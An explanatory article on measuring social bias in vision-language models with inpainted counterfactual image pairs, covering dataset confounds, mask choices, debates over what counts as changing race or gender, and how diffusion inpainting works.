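# Inpainted image pairs as a test for bias in vision models, and how editing errors distort the result

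## Why bias tests use edited versions of the same image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and either answers in text or scores how well an image and a phrase match. People use these models to caption photographs, search image collections, and judge people, for example when screening job candidates. A bias test checks whether a model's output depends on a visible trait of the person in the picture when it should not. The trait being tested is called the target attribute, and is most often perceived race or perceived gender. Researchers say "perceived" because a photograph shows how someone looks to others, not how they identify.

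One way to run such a test is to edit images. The researcher starts with a photograph or a generated image and makes a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the person or to some part of the body. An image generator then fills the marked area with new content that fits the rest of the image, a step called inpainting. Repeating this step with different instructions produces a matched set of two or more versions of the scene that should differ only in the target attribute. The researcher asks the VLM the same question about each version and compares the answers.

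Bias tests use edited versions of the same image because photographs of different groups differ in much besides the group. Collecting photographs of men and women, asking a model about all of them, and comparing the average answers would be much less work, but those other differences could also affect the averages. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists background, clothing, pose, lighting and image quality among the things that can vary along with race and gender, so a gap in the answers may come from any of them. Each of these is a confound, which is a difference between the compared images, other than the target attribute, that can also change the model's answer.

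### What else differs between photographs of different groups

In two large collections of everyday photographs, COCO and OpenImages, pictures of women and pictures of men differ even in their backgrounds and average colors. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart after removing most of each picture. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. With a rectangle covering the whole person, the classifier still reached 70.8% on COCO and 63.0% on OpenImages. When they reduced each image to its average amounts of red, green and blue, the scores were 58.0% and 59.1%. They attribute the color result to many of the men standing on grassy sports fields and many of the women appearing close up.

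Skin tone shows a similar but weaker pattern. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had crowdworkers record the apparent skin tone and gender of 28,315 people in COCO. Lighter-skinned people appeared more with indoor objects and darker-skinned people more with outdoor ones. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes each appeared more than 13 times as often with lighter-skinned people as with darker-skinned people, although images of lighter-skinned people were only about 7 times as common overall. A classifier trained to predict skin tone from the scenes alone, with the people covered, scored 55.4% (±4.9), barely above guessing.

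Models learn mostly from the web, which is much larger than COCO and was not assembled by a dataset's makers. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train several popular models. They then looked for the topics most closely associated with each combination of perceived race and gender. These included basketball and football for Black men, firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers for White women. Middle Eastern people appeared in images with crime-related captions about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict.

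Models also learn these associations. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each of many social categories, such as occupations and roles, appeared with women and with men in the data. A straight-line fit on those counts accounted for 60–70% of the variation in gender bias across categories, both in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to phrases, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. So when a test uses ordinary photographs, the surroundings differ by group both in the test images and in the data the model learned from.

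### The causal graph

A small diagram makes the problem precise. It has three nodes: the target attribute, say gender ($G$); the other features of the image, such as objects, colours and background ($B$); and the model's output ($O$). One arrow runs straight from $G$ to $O$. This is the effect that a bias test wants to measure. A second route runs from $G$ to $B$ and on from $B$ to $O$, since the groups appear in different settings and the settings affect the answer. For a feature that takes a handful of values, the chance of output $o$ for group $g$ is

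$$p(o \mid g) = \sum_b p(o \mid g, b)\, p(b \mid g).$$

A comparison of group averages combines the effects of the model's behaviour with those of the habits of photographers and the people who assembled the dataset.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can this person become a nurse?" for 60% of indoor pictures and 40% of outdoor pictures, whatever the person's gender. If 70% of the women in the test are indoors but only 50% of the men are, the model answers "yes" for 54% of the women and 50% of the men. The test shows a four-point gap even though gender has no effect on the model's answers. With other numbers, the difference in settings could hide a real gap.

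A matched set shows each scene once with a woman and once with a man, so $p(b \mid g)$ is the same for both groups. This removes the second route, through $B$, and leaves only the direct effect of $G$ to produce a gap. The edit must leave $B$ unchanged for this to work. If the editing tool softens the lighting or changes the collar every time it paints a woman, the edits themselves make $B$ depend on $G$ again.

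### How far the surroundings move a bias score

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (International Conference on Computer Vision, 2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues tried to measure how much this second route matters in practice. They worked with four sets of photographs that researchers commonly use to test for gender bias: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. After they dropped images with several people, the sets ranged from 4,724 to 28,785 images.

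They first tested whether other features of an image vary with gender, much as Meister and colleagues had done. On gender-balanced samples, where guessing gives 50%, a classifier given only a list of the detected objects identified gender correctly in 70.6% to 81.3% of images, depending on the benchmark. The lists can include clothing such as skirts, which must help. Accuracy was 58.3% to 66.3% with the background alone and 56.3% to 68.0% with coarse colour. With lighting, it was close to chance on every benchmark except PHASE.

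To test whether image features affect a model's output, the researchers altered those features and ran the bias test again. They shifted the hue, changed the brightness, blurred the background, or blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, always leaving the person in place. They asked six VLMs that answer in text, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about personality, skills and suitable occupations, with questions such as "Is the person in this image friendly?". The bias score for these models was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. Five CLIP-type models ranked images by how well they matched a neutral phrase such as "A photo of a doctor", and their bias score measured how far the top thousand images were from an even split.

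Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the bias score of one text-answering model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, by 20.1% on average, and that of the CLIP model ViT-B/32 by 16.6%. The effect varied widely between datasets. LLaVA-OneVision's score changed by 2.7% on PHASE and 35.3% on MIAP. Lightly blurring the background sometimes had larger effects, up to 175% for a text-answering model and 43% for a CLIP model. Changing the brightness, the feature least tied to gender, mostly changed the scores by less than 10%. Removing some objects also changed how the models ranked on FACET, where Qwen2-VL went from the least biased text-answering model to the second most biased.

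These percentages are hard to interpret without the raw scores. According to the *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, LLaVA-OneVision's original gap on COCO-gender was 1.13 percentage points in favour of women, and masking a tenth of the objects increased it to 1.48, a relative change of 31% but an absolute change of about a third of a point. Many of the largest percentages come from dividing by a tiny original gap. A tiny average gap can still hide larger gaps on single questions that point in opposite directions. The CLIP models' original scores were further from zero, so their percentages are easier to trust.

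In the raw scores, masking a tenth of the objects lowered the measured bias for all five CLIP models on all four benchmarks, while lightly blurring the background raised it. Objects may have been adding to the skew while backgrounds diluted it, or a blurred background may simply make the person stand out more. Either way, confounds can hide bias as well as make a model look biased when it isn't. On COCO-gender, blurring raised LLaVA-OneVision's gap from 1.13 points to 3.01, so a tester who saw only the original photographs might have called the model fairer than it is.

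Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks capture responses to these other features rather than actual gender bias. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. A black rectangle over a handbag is unusual in a photograph, and a model may react to the rectangle as well as to the loss of the handbag. The experiment therefore shows that the scores are fragile, but not how much of the original gap the handbag explained.

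They chose such crude alterations deliberately because, they argue, image generators carry stereotypes of their own and may alter several attributes at once even under careful instructions. This objection applies fully to inpainted pairs. They propose keeping ordinary photographs and publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to these alterations. A model whose gap of 0.05 changes by 10% would then count as more reliably unbiased than one whose gap of 0.03 changes by 50%. Readers can use the sensitivity to judge how far to trust the score, but they still can't tell what the gap would be if men and women appeared in the same scenes. A matched set of images can show this, provided the edit changes nothing but the person's apparent gender.

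### Why a picture has no word to swap

Testing for bias is easier in text-only language models. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "the woman is shopping". Replacing "woman" with "man" changes the gender but keeps the rest of the meaning and the grammar intact. This kind of swap occasionally produces nonsense, such as "he gave birth", but it works for most sentences and takes almost no effort. A photograph has no single part that can be swapped like a word. The signs of gender are spread over face, hair, build and clothes, and no edit to the pixels can change them and guarantee that everything else stays the same.

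Researchers can look for closely matched images among existing photographs. Zhao and colleagues did this for skin tone by covering the people, comparing the remaining scenes numerically, and pairing each image of a darker-skinned person with the most similar image of a lighter-skinned one. When they kept only the closest 40% of pairs, a classifier could no longer tell the two groups' scenes apart. But this left 876 images out of almost 11,000, and they did not match on what the people were wearing or doing.

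The other option is to create the matching image. Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022), in *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, showed why this is needed using a set of shopping pictures. They hid the last word of captions such as "the woman is shopping" and measured the probability that the model gave to "shopping". The setting and background objects affected that probability more than the shopper's gender did. They therefore used the tested model's internals to calculate an adversarial change, which alters the pixels slightly so that this model identifies a woman as a man. The scene stays the same, but the woman also looks the same to a human, so Lee and colleagues call it debatable whether the result is truly a counterfactual image. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which makers of commercial models rarely give.

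Zhang and colleagues rejected generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, because a GAN edit can alter the background along with the person. *Gender Slopes* (Joo and Kärkkäinen, 2020) used a related network to make faces look gradually more feminine or masculine, or to shift their perceived race. To limit unwanted changes, Joo and Kärkkäinen pasted only the facial skin back into the original photograph, so that hair and background stayed the same, and they held traits such as smiling and youth fixed. They then sent the results to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai.

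Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated whole faces with a GAN and varied skin tone, hair length and other traits separately. An earlier study of gender classifiers, which used portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia, had found the most errors on darker-skinned women. But almost no light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so skin colour and hair length were correlated. On the matched synthetic faces, Balakrishnan and colleagues traced the errors to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not to skin colour. Their result suggests collecting more pictures of women with short hair, whereas an engineer who relied on the earlier study would collect more pictures of dark-skinned women.

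The result holds for two classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, and for faces without a surrounding scene. Testing whether a VLM recognizes a Black doctor as a doctor also requires an image with the white coat and the clinic, and a generator that can repaint the person within that scene.

### An early test with inpainting, from start to finish

By 2023, diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, could make such edits reasonably well. Lui, Chia and colleagues built a complete test around a diffusion model in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023). The generator and the tested models are now old, but most later tests have the same stages.

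The study covered five occupations: car mechanic, chef, commercial pilot, doctor and firefighter. It used generated source images, partly because inpainting worked better on them than on real photographs, and partly because mixing real and synthetic content might introduce a confound. Stable Diffusion XL produced 5,000 to 10,000 images per occupation from short prompts beginning "A photo of the face of". Where the job was hard to recognise, the prompt also described the outfit, such as a white coat and stethoscope for the doctor.

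To filter out failed images, the researchers used a model that answers questions about images to check whether the occupation was visible, whether the limbs looked distorted and how real the picture seemed. About 2,000 images per occupation remained. To create the masks, a program called Grounding DINO drew a box around the person, and another, Segment Anything, traced the outline inside it. Stable Diffusion XL then repainted the masked person four times, with the word "Black", "Caucasian", "Asian" or "Indian" placed before the occupation in the prompt. The researchers labelled the "Asian" version East Asian because most of the faces it produced looked East Asian to them.

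The repainting did not always produce the requested group, so Lui and colleagues ran every version through FairFace, a classifier of perceived race, and kept a set only if FairFace's label matched the requested group for all four versions. They then drew 1,200 of these sets for each of five occupations, for a total of 24,000 images.

Crowdworkers then looked at 4,000 of these images. They saw no obvious quality problem with the person in 85.1% of judgements, and named the same group as the prompt in 91.0%. The quality figure was 77.4% for mechanics and 91.5% for firefighters, but it did not differ significantly between the four groups. The lack of a significant group difference is more reassuring than the overall figure, because flaws that affect all groups equally are less likely to look like bias. Still, about one judgement in seven did not rate the person as free of obvious flaws, even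 after two rounds of automatic filtering.

The researchers gave three versions of CLIP and a similar model, FLAVA, a list of job titles and recorded which title each model matched to each image. With an easy list, where the alternatives to "doctor" included "nurse" and "driver", the models were right 92.0% to 98.9% of the time, with little difference between groups. A harder list included similar jobs, such as "physician assistant" for the doctor and "line cook" for the chef, and accuracy fell to between 68.6% and 90.1%. On this list, accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for the Black versions than for the Caucasian versions of the same scenes, and 3.2 points lower for both the East Asian and the Indian versions.

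| Model | Accuracy, hard list | Consistency within sets |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 90.1% | 0.983 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 68.6% | 0.884 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 79.8% | 0.849 |
| CLIP (LAION-400M) | 75.1% | 0.835 |

The last column is the fairness metric that Lui and colleagues defined, which approaches 1 when a model gives the right job nearly the same probability in all four versions of a scene. FLAVA's lead may be partly due to a poorer vocabulary. The researchers suspect that its smaller training set limited the job titles it learned, so it was not likely to choose "physician assistant" instead of the right job.

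Two of the CLIP models labelled Black chefs "line cook" about twice as often as Caucasian chefs, and most of the CLIP models tended to mislabel Black, Indian and East Asian pilots as flight stewards. All three CLIP models recognised Black doctors less often than Caucasian ones, by 10 to 24 points. But the CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised Indian and East Asian doctors 12 points more often than Caucasian ones.

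A strength of the design is that all four versions were repainted in the same way, so the test never compares an edited picture with an untouched one. But the mask covered the whole person, so the versions differ in jacket, posture and expression as well as face, and only the surroundings stay the same. This makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to race. A slightly plainer jacket, for example, could lead a model to label a chef as a line cook. Lui and colleagues checked small samples of the errors and found most of the misclassified images similar to their correctly classified counterparts, which is evidence against large differences but doesn't rule out small ones.

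The edits sometimes changed the person's apparent gender along with the race. A smaller collection, made to check whether this mattered, specified the gender in every prompt, and the four models kept their order on the fairness metric. That supports the ranking but does not separately confirm the gaps for chefs, doctors and pilots, the results that a change of clothes could most easily distort.

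## Deciding what to change and drawing the mask

Before editing an image, the researcher has to decide which pixels the generator may change, and that choice determines what the test can measure. Suppose the source image shows a white woman in blue scrubs standing beside a patient in bed on a hospital ward. She has her hair in a bun, a badge on her chest and one bare hand on a drip stand. The researcher wants to know whether a VLM becomes less likely to call her a nurse, or rates her as less competent, if she appears to be Black. The mask could cover her skin, her face, her face and hair, or her whole body.

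### Four masks for one nurse

| Mask | What changes | What stays | What a gap in the answers shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin only | Colour of the face, neck, forearms and hands | Facial features, hair, build, scrubs, pose | A reaction to skin tone |
| Face | Facial features and the colour of the face | Hair, neck, hands, build, scrubs, pose | A reaction to a face on this particular body |
| Face and hair | The face, plus the texture, length and style of the hair | Neck, hands, build, scrubs, pose | A reaction to several cues that usually go together |
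| Whole person | Everything about her, including scrubs, badge and posture | The ward and the patient | A reaction to a Black nurse as the generator typically depicts one |

A skin mask alone does not guarantee a test of skin tone, because it limits where the inpainting model paints but not what it paints. The mask covers the face, so a model prompted with "a Black nurse" will probably draw a new nose and mouth as well as darker skin. To test skin tone by itself, the researcher also has to keep the facial features unchanged, for instance by recolouring the skin instead of redrawing it.

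The same model can show a gap with one mask and none with another. If a model associates long hair with nurses but doesn't rely on faces, editing only the face will show no gap, while an edit that also shortens the hair will show one. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran into a version of this problem in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, where they changed the apparent sex of people in photographs of faces using an instruction editor, which works from a written request without a mask. Their annotators judged whether each edit had worked by looking at nine features, including facial hair, jawline, brow ridge and hairline. The researchers added make-up as a tenth, although it is not a sex characteristic, because the editor tended to remove it when making a woman look like a man. The list did not include hair length, which they regard as correlated with sex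 in photographs but not caused by it.

Jung and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise blond hair and measured fairness in two ways. One training method cut the share of predictions that flipped after the edit from 10.26% to 2.53%. But on ordinary photographs, the largest gap in how the classifier labelled men and women with the same true hair colour grew from 47.10 to 51.01 points. They attribute this to features such as hair length, which the edit was supposed to leave alone and the classifier can still use. A model can therefore do well on a test with narrow edits and still treat men and women very differently in practice.

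A wider mask covers more of these cues, but it also increases the area where the generator can add stereotypes of its own. For example, Lui and colleagues' whole-person masks allowed the chef's jacket to change along with the chef.

### Race and gender as bundles of traits

Several philosophers and social scientists doubt that "change only race" has a single meaning, so it is disputed whether changing a few chosen cues counts as changing race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should treat race as a bundle of separable elements, not as one fixed characteristic. They think two kinds of study may then support causal claims. One measures the effect of exposing someone to a racial cue, which is what an edited photograph does. The other varies one element within a single group. With images, the second kind could compare Black nurses who differ only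 in hairstyle.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to separating the elements in this way. Causal diagrams like the one with $G$, $B$ and $O$ rely on modularity, the assumption that one causal link can be changed while the others keep working as before. They use religion to show where this fails. Attending Sunday Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of being Catholic, not effects of it. A researcher can compare a Catholic who attends Mass with one who doesn't, but this does not separate Catholicism from the Mass, which remains a Catholic practice even if one person stays at home.

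They say the same about sex. A well-known diagram of graduate admissions at Berkeley has an arrow from sex to choice of department, as though sex existed first and then caused men to choose mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see the association between men and mathematics as part of what sex means in society. Similarly, if a researcher gives the nurse a man's face, the pixels of the scrubs stay the same, but the picture now shows a man in a job that many people associate with women.

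*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a man and a woman who go to job interviews with similar CVs, give similar answers, and both wear make-up and a skirt. Someone defending this comparison could say that it isolates gender, since everything else is the same. A critic would reply that it compares a woman who follows the usual norms of dress with a man who breaks them. Replacing only the face with a man's in a photograph of a woman in a skirt creates the same kind of pair.

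Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes the broadest version of the objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. On this view, calling something discrimination both describes it and judges it wrong, so a comparison with what would have happened otherwise cannot detect discrimination by itself. Detecting it also requires an account of what the social category consists of and a moral theory of fair treatment. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) applies this line of criticism to algorithms and concludes that counterfactual tests of fairness might require an incoherent theory of what race is.

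### Claiming only the effect of a stated cue

A researcher can accept much of this criticism and still run the test by making a narrower claim, such as "The model rates this nurse lower when her face looks Black to most viewers." This claim is about a visual cue, so it can be true under any account of what race is.

Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, defends such tests using a famous hiring experiment. The experimenters sent employers CVs with either typically Black or typically white names, and the CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks. The experimenters changed a signal of race rather than anyone's race, but Weinberger argues that the result is still evidence about race because names are a fairly reliable sign of it outside the experiment.

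Weinberger also answers Kohler-Hausmann's thought experiment about a society in which Non-Royals step off the pavement to let Royals pass. People recognise Royals by their purple capes and sticks. Kohler-Hausmann argues that studying the effect of capes would miss the reason for the behaviour, which is the social hierarchy. Weinberger agrees that such a study would not explain the hierarchy, but says that giving a Non-Royal a cape and stick is a perfectly good way to find out whether people on that pavement treat the two groups differently.

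This defence holds only if the experimenter sets the signal to what it would be if the person really belonged to the other group. That condition matters for masks, because darkening the skin of an otherwise unchanged white woman may not meet it. The result may not look like any nurse in the model's training data. Weinberger also rejects the interview study with two people in the same dress, because they differ in whether they conform to norms as well as in sex. So the smaller claim still requires an argument that the chosen cue is a good signal of the group. Weinberger criticises Sen and Wasow for giving no rule for deciding which elements belong in the bundle, so they cannot explain why a particular cue is the right one to change.

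Mossé and colleagues propose that a researcher can go further and speak of the effect of race if the different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. They treat race as a summary of more detailed attributes, much as "red" is a summary of crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at red things of every shade, we can say that it pecks because they are red. That explanation would be misleading if the bird pecked only at crimson.

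A researcher can check this fairly easily by editing the same photographs with several masks and comparing the gaps. Similar gaps across masks support a claim about perceived race. If a gap appears only when the hair changes, the researcher should report an effect of hair.

Mossé and colleagues also point out that researchers can hold a feature fixed without claiming that it is unrelated to gender. A researcher may keep the skirt to find out how a model treats men in skirts. They then need to argue that men and women in skirts should be treated the same, which is a moral claim that can't be settled by comparing images.

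### What the model infers from the cue

Even if the researcher claims only that the new face changed the answers, it is still unclear why it did. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, distinguish between exposing people to a cue and causing them to perceive race, which may bring many other beliefs with it. They imagine an experiment in a society that believes in witches, where people watch a woman move her lips and wave a small stick. They see someone talking to herself if she wears a flat hat, but a witch casting a spell with a wand if she has a pointy hat and warts. A VLM might likewise treat the woman by the bed as a nurse in one version and as a cleaner in the other, although her scrubs are identical.

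This is a familiar problem in survey research. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, discuss surveys about whether people would support an attack on an imaginary country developing nuclear weapons. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the country is a democracy, and the others read that it is not. The aim is to measure the effect of democracy on support for an attack. But people who read "a democracy" are also more likely to think the country is in Europe, which may also affect their answers.

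Let $Z_i$ be the version that person $i$ reads, and let $B_i$ be what that person believes about the background, such as where the country is. The two versions are information equivalent if

$$B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This follows from a stronger requirement, the exclusion restriction, under which the wording affects the answer only through the belief that the researcher meant to change. If information equivalence fails, the difference between the two groups is still a valid estimate of the effect of changing the words, but it may have no connection to the effect of believing that the country is a democracy.

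The same distinction applies to edited photographs. The difference in the model's output between two versions of the nurse photograph measures the effect of swapping the pixels, whatever the model infers from them. Attributing that effect to her race, rather than to what the model infers about her job or age, requires information equivalence. Even a perfect mask can't guarantee this, because the model may interpret the unchanged pixels of her badge differently in the two versions.

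Dafoe and colleagues expect violations to be common. If people know roughly which things go together and update their beliefs sensibly, learning one fact will change their estimates of everything that correlates with it. Girrbach and colleagues found that race and gender correlate with occupations and settings in the images VLMs learn from, so there is good reason to expect VLMs to make similar inferences.

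To detect violations, Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask about background features that the change should not affect. For the nurse, the researcher could ask the model how old she is, what her job is, and whether she works at the hospital. If the model calls the white version a nurse and the Black version a visitor, a gap in rated competence may come from the difference in perceived job. Whether that counts as a confound depends on the claim. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would want to know about the mistake. But the gap would not show that the model rates Black nurses lower when it recognises them as nurses.

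Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways of preventing the problem. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating background details helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with the rest. The third was to describe a situation in which something close to chance had decided whether the country was a democracy. This tended to reduce the differences in all the background beliefs, though it raised other issues. It is hard to see how to do this in a photograph. Stating details is easier, because the badge can be legible or the question can refer to "this nurse". These results come from people, so a researcher would have to use placebo questions to check whether stating the details works on a VLM.

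### Turning a phrase into a mask

Once the researcher has chosen a region, software has to find it in what may be thousands of images. The usual method, which Lui and colleagues used, pairs Grounding DINO with Segment Anything. Grounding DINO finds the object from a phrase, such as "nurse". Segment Anything needs only a box or a point marking the object's location, not a description of the object.

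A newer version, SAM 3, takes a short noun phrase, an example image or both, and produces masks directly, without a separate program to draw the boxes. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested SAM 3 and older combinations of programs on 2,146 edited images, each with a correct phrase and a misleading one. The models often outlined the object accurately even when given the misleading phrase. For example, SAM 3 confidently outlined a teddy bear in a snowy landscape when the prompt was "polar bear".

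These programs can therefore draw good outlines but be unreliable at identifying what is inside them. If the researcher asks for "nurse", a clean mask is not evidence that the person inside it is the nurse rather than a visitor. Asking for "bare forearm" might produce a neat mask of a sleeve, although Liang and colleagues mostly tested whole objects, not body parts.

### Masking only the skin

Small regions such as skin are harder to mask than whole people. Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) built a method for them in *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*. One network marks the people in a photograph. If it finds any, a second network, trained on photographs with annotated skin, marks the skin. The final mask keeps only the pixels that both networks marked. The paper describes this as an intersection, but the printed formula has the sign for a union, which would also cover the clothes.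 An inpainting model called BrushNet then fills the mask, using the original image and a deliberately plain prompt such as "A photo of a woman", and leaves the clothes, hair and background unchanged.

Sirotkin and colleagues compared their masks with those of Language-SAM, a program that combines Grounding DINO with Segment Anything 2. Given the prompt "skin", Language-SAM masked the entire person. They show a few examples but report no score, so it is unclear how often this happens. The comparison also predates SAM 3. Still, this failure would turn a skin edit into a whole-person edit without warning, so it helps to check a sample of masks before generating any images.

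The researchers used their method to make a male and a female version of each of 606,041 photographs of people from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. To measure realism, they compared these versions with real photographs using FID, KID and CMMD. All three metrics measure how far apart two collections of images are in the features that a trained network extracts, so lower scores are better. For comparison, the researchers also scored images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the Conceptual Captions text, and two existing sets of synthetic counterfactuals, COCO-Counterfactuals and SocialCounterfactuals.

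| Images | FID | KID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint Counterfactuals | 17.02 | 0.008 | 0.359 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.59 | 0.017 | 0.250 |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | 39.28 | 0.022 | 0.411 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 54.86 | 0.045 | 0.496 |

The edited images in Pinpoint Counterfactuals came closest to real photographs on two of the three measures. This is not very surprising, because most of each edited image is a real photograph, while the alternatives are entirely synthetic. The scores are weak evidence of whether the new faces look right. The comparison also doesn't show how much realism comes from using a smaller mask, because none of the alternatives repaints a whole person inside a real photograph.

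Sirotkin and colleagues also checked whether a bias test gives similar results on edited and real images. On real photographs, a CLIP model recognised the gender of 92.8% of women and 78.4% of men, a gap of 14.4 points. The gap was 5.0 points on their edited images and 0.5 on SocialCounterfactuals. They take this as evidence that their images reflect the model's bias more faithfully than SocialCounterfactuals does. But the gap on real photographs also includes the effects of clothing and surroundings, which a matched set is meant to remove, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily less accurate. The model also recognised the gender of far more of the edited men than the real ones, 92.3%, perhaps because the generator draws unusually typical men. The researchers mention beards and make-up as stereotypes that may remain inside the mask.

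### Errors at the edge of the mask

Masks are rarely exact. If the outline of the nurse's face falls slightly inside the true edge, a thin rim of her original skin remains around the new face. The standard remedy is dilation, which expands the mask. Sirotkin and colleagues use a 3×3 square, which expands it by one pixel in every direction, including diagonally. A larger dilation corrects larger errors, but it also starts to cover the collar and hair, which a skin edit should preserve.

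Dilation does not help when the mask misses an entire body part. If it covers the nurse's face but not the hand on the drip stand, the edited picture has a Black face and a white hand. These give the VLM conflicting signals about her race, and the oddness of the picture may also affect its answer. A face-only mask, as in Chen and colleagues' test, can cause this even when the software works perfectly, because it excludes the neck and hands by design. The researcher can add them to the mask or choose photographs in which they are hidden.

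A mask can also include too many people. In Sirotkin and colleagues' method, everyone in a photograph ends up with the same gender, because one mask covers all the skin and one prompt fills it. In the ward photograph, this would change the patient along with the nurse, and the researcher couldn't tell which change had affected the model's output. To avoid this, the researcher needs a separate mask for each person and a reliable way to pick the right one.

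Even an accurate mask can leave traces of the original person. A mask that covers only the nurse's skin leaves her bun in place when the prompt specifies a man. A whole-person mask removes the bun but keeps the outline of her bun, shoulders and waist, which the generator has to fill. A loose box gives the generator more freedom, but it also contains part of the bed and the drip stand, which the generator may redraw unless another mask protects them.

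The effect of leftover hair and clothing depends on how heavily the model relies on them, and an experiment by Sirotkin and colleagues suggests that this reliance can be heavy. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on their edited images and then tested how well it recognised people's gender. The model recognised 95.7% of men after training on edits that kept everyone's original gender, but only 29.5% after training on edits that switched it, which gave the "men" in training the hair and clothes of women. The researchers suspect that CLIP models learn gender mainly from clothing and context rather than the body. That can't be the whole explanation, since recognition of women stayed above 98% in both cases. Still, the result makes a small gap after a skin or face edit ambiguous. The model may be treating men and women alike, or it may still be classifying the edited nurse as a woman. Having the model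 classify the person's apparent gender in each version would help distinguish these possibilities.

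## How diffusion and flow models fill the masked region

If the mask covers the nurse's face, the inpainting program has to produce a new one that fits the neck, the lighting and the rest of the ward. The program takes the photograph, the mask and a prompt such as "a photo of a Black woman". It puts noise into the masked area, and a neural network turns the noise into a new face over a few dozen steps. The details of this process affect how much of the old face remains, how closely the edit follows the mask, and how similar the versions in a matched set are.

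### One edit from start to finish

Most current generators work on a compressed copy of the image because processing every pixel is slow. An autoencoder, a pair of networks, compresses the photograph into a small array of numbers called the latent and later decodes it back into pixels. Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski (2022), in *Blended Latent Diffusion*, adapted masked editing to work on the latent. *BrushNet* (2024) describes their method as the default for inpainting in widely used image-generation software.

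The program encodes the source photograph as a latent $z^{\text{src}}$ and shrinks the mask to the same width and height. Then it adds noise. If $z_0$ is a clean latent and $\epsilon$ is an array of random numbers from a normal distribution, the noisy latent at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when $t$ is small and close to 0 when $t$ is large, so $z_t$ ranges from an almost clean latent to almost pure noise. During training, the network receives noisy latents along with their captions and learns to predict the noise. With a prompt $c$, its prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ gives an estimate of the clean latent:

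$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\, z_t - \sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c).$$

Early estimates $\hat z_0$ are vague, so the program uses each one only to make a slightly less noisy latent, then runs the network again.

Nothing so far protects the ward, since each step changes the entire latent. The program therefore throws away the generated latent outside the mask and puts back the source latent, with noise added to match:

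$$z_{t-1} = m \odot z^{\text{gen}}_{t-1} + (1-m)\odot\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\, z^{\text{src}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon\right).$$

Here $m$ is 1 where the program may paint and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies arrays entry by entry. The noise levels have to match because the network trained on latents that were equally noisy everywhere, so a noisy face in a clean ward would be unlike anything in its training data. Immediately after this replacement, the new face and the old surroundings may not fit together, but the next denoising step works on both and makes them more consistent. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels, but it does not reproduce even the unedited parts exactly.

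### What eightfold compression does to the edge of an ear

The autoencoder in Stability AI's *stable diffusion 2 inpainting* model reduces an image's width and height by a factor of eight, so each cell of the resulting latent corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell holds four numbers. A photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, becomes a latent of 128 by 128 cells, or 65,536 numbers instead of about 3.1 million.

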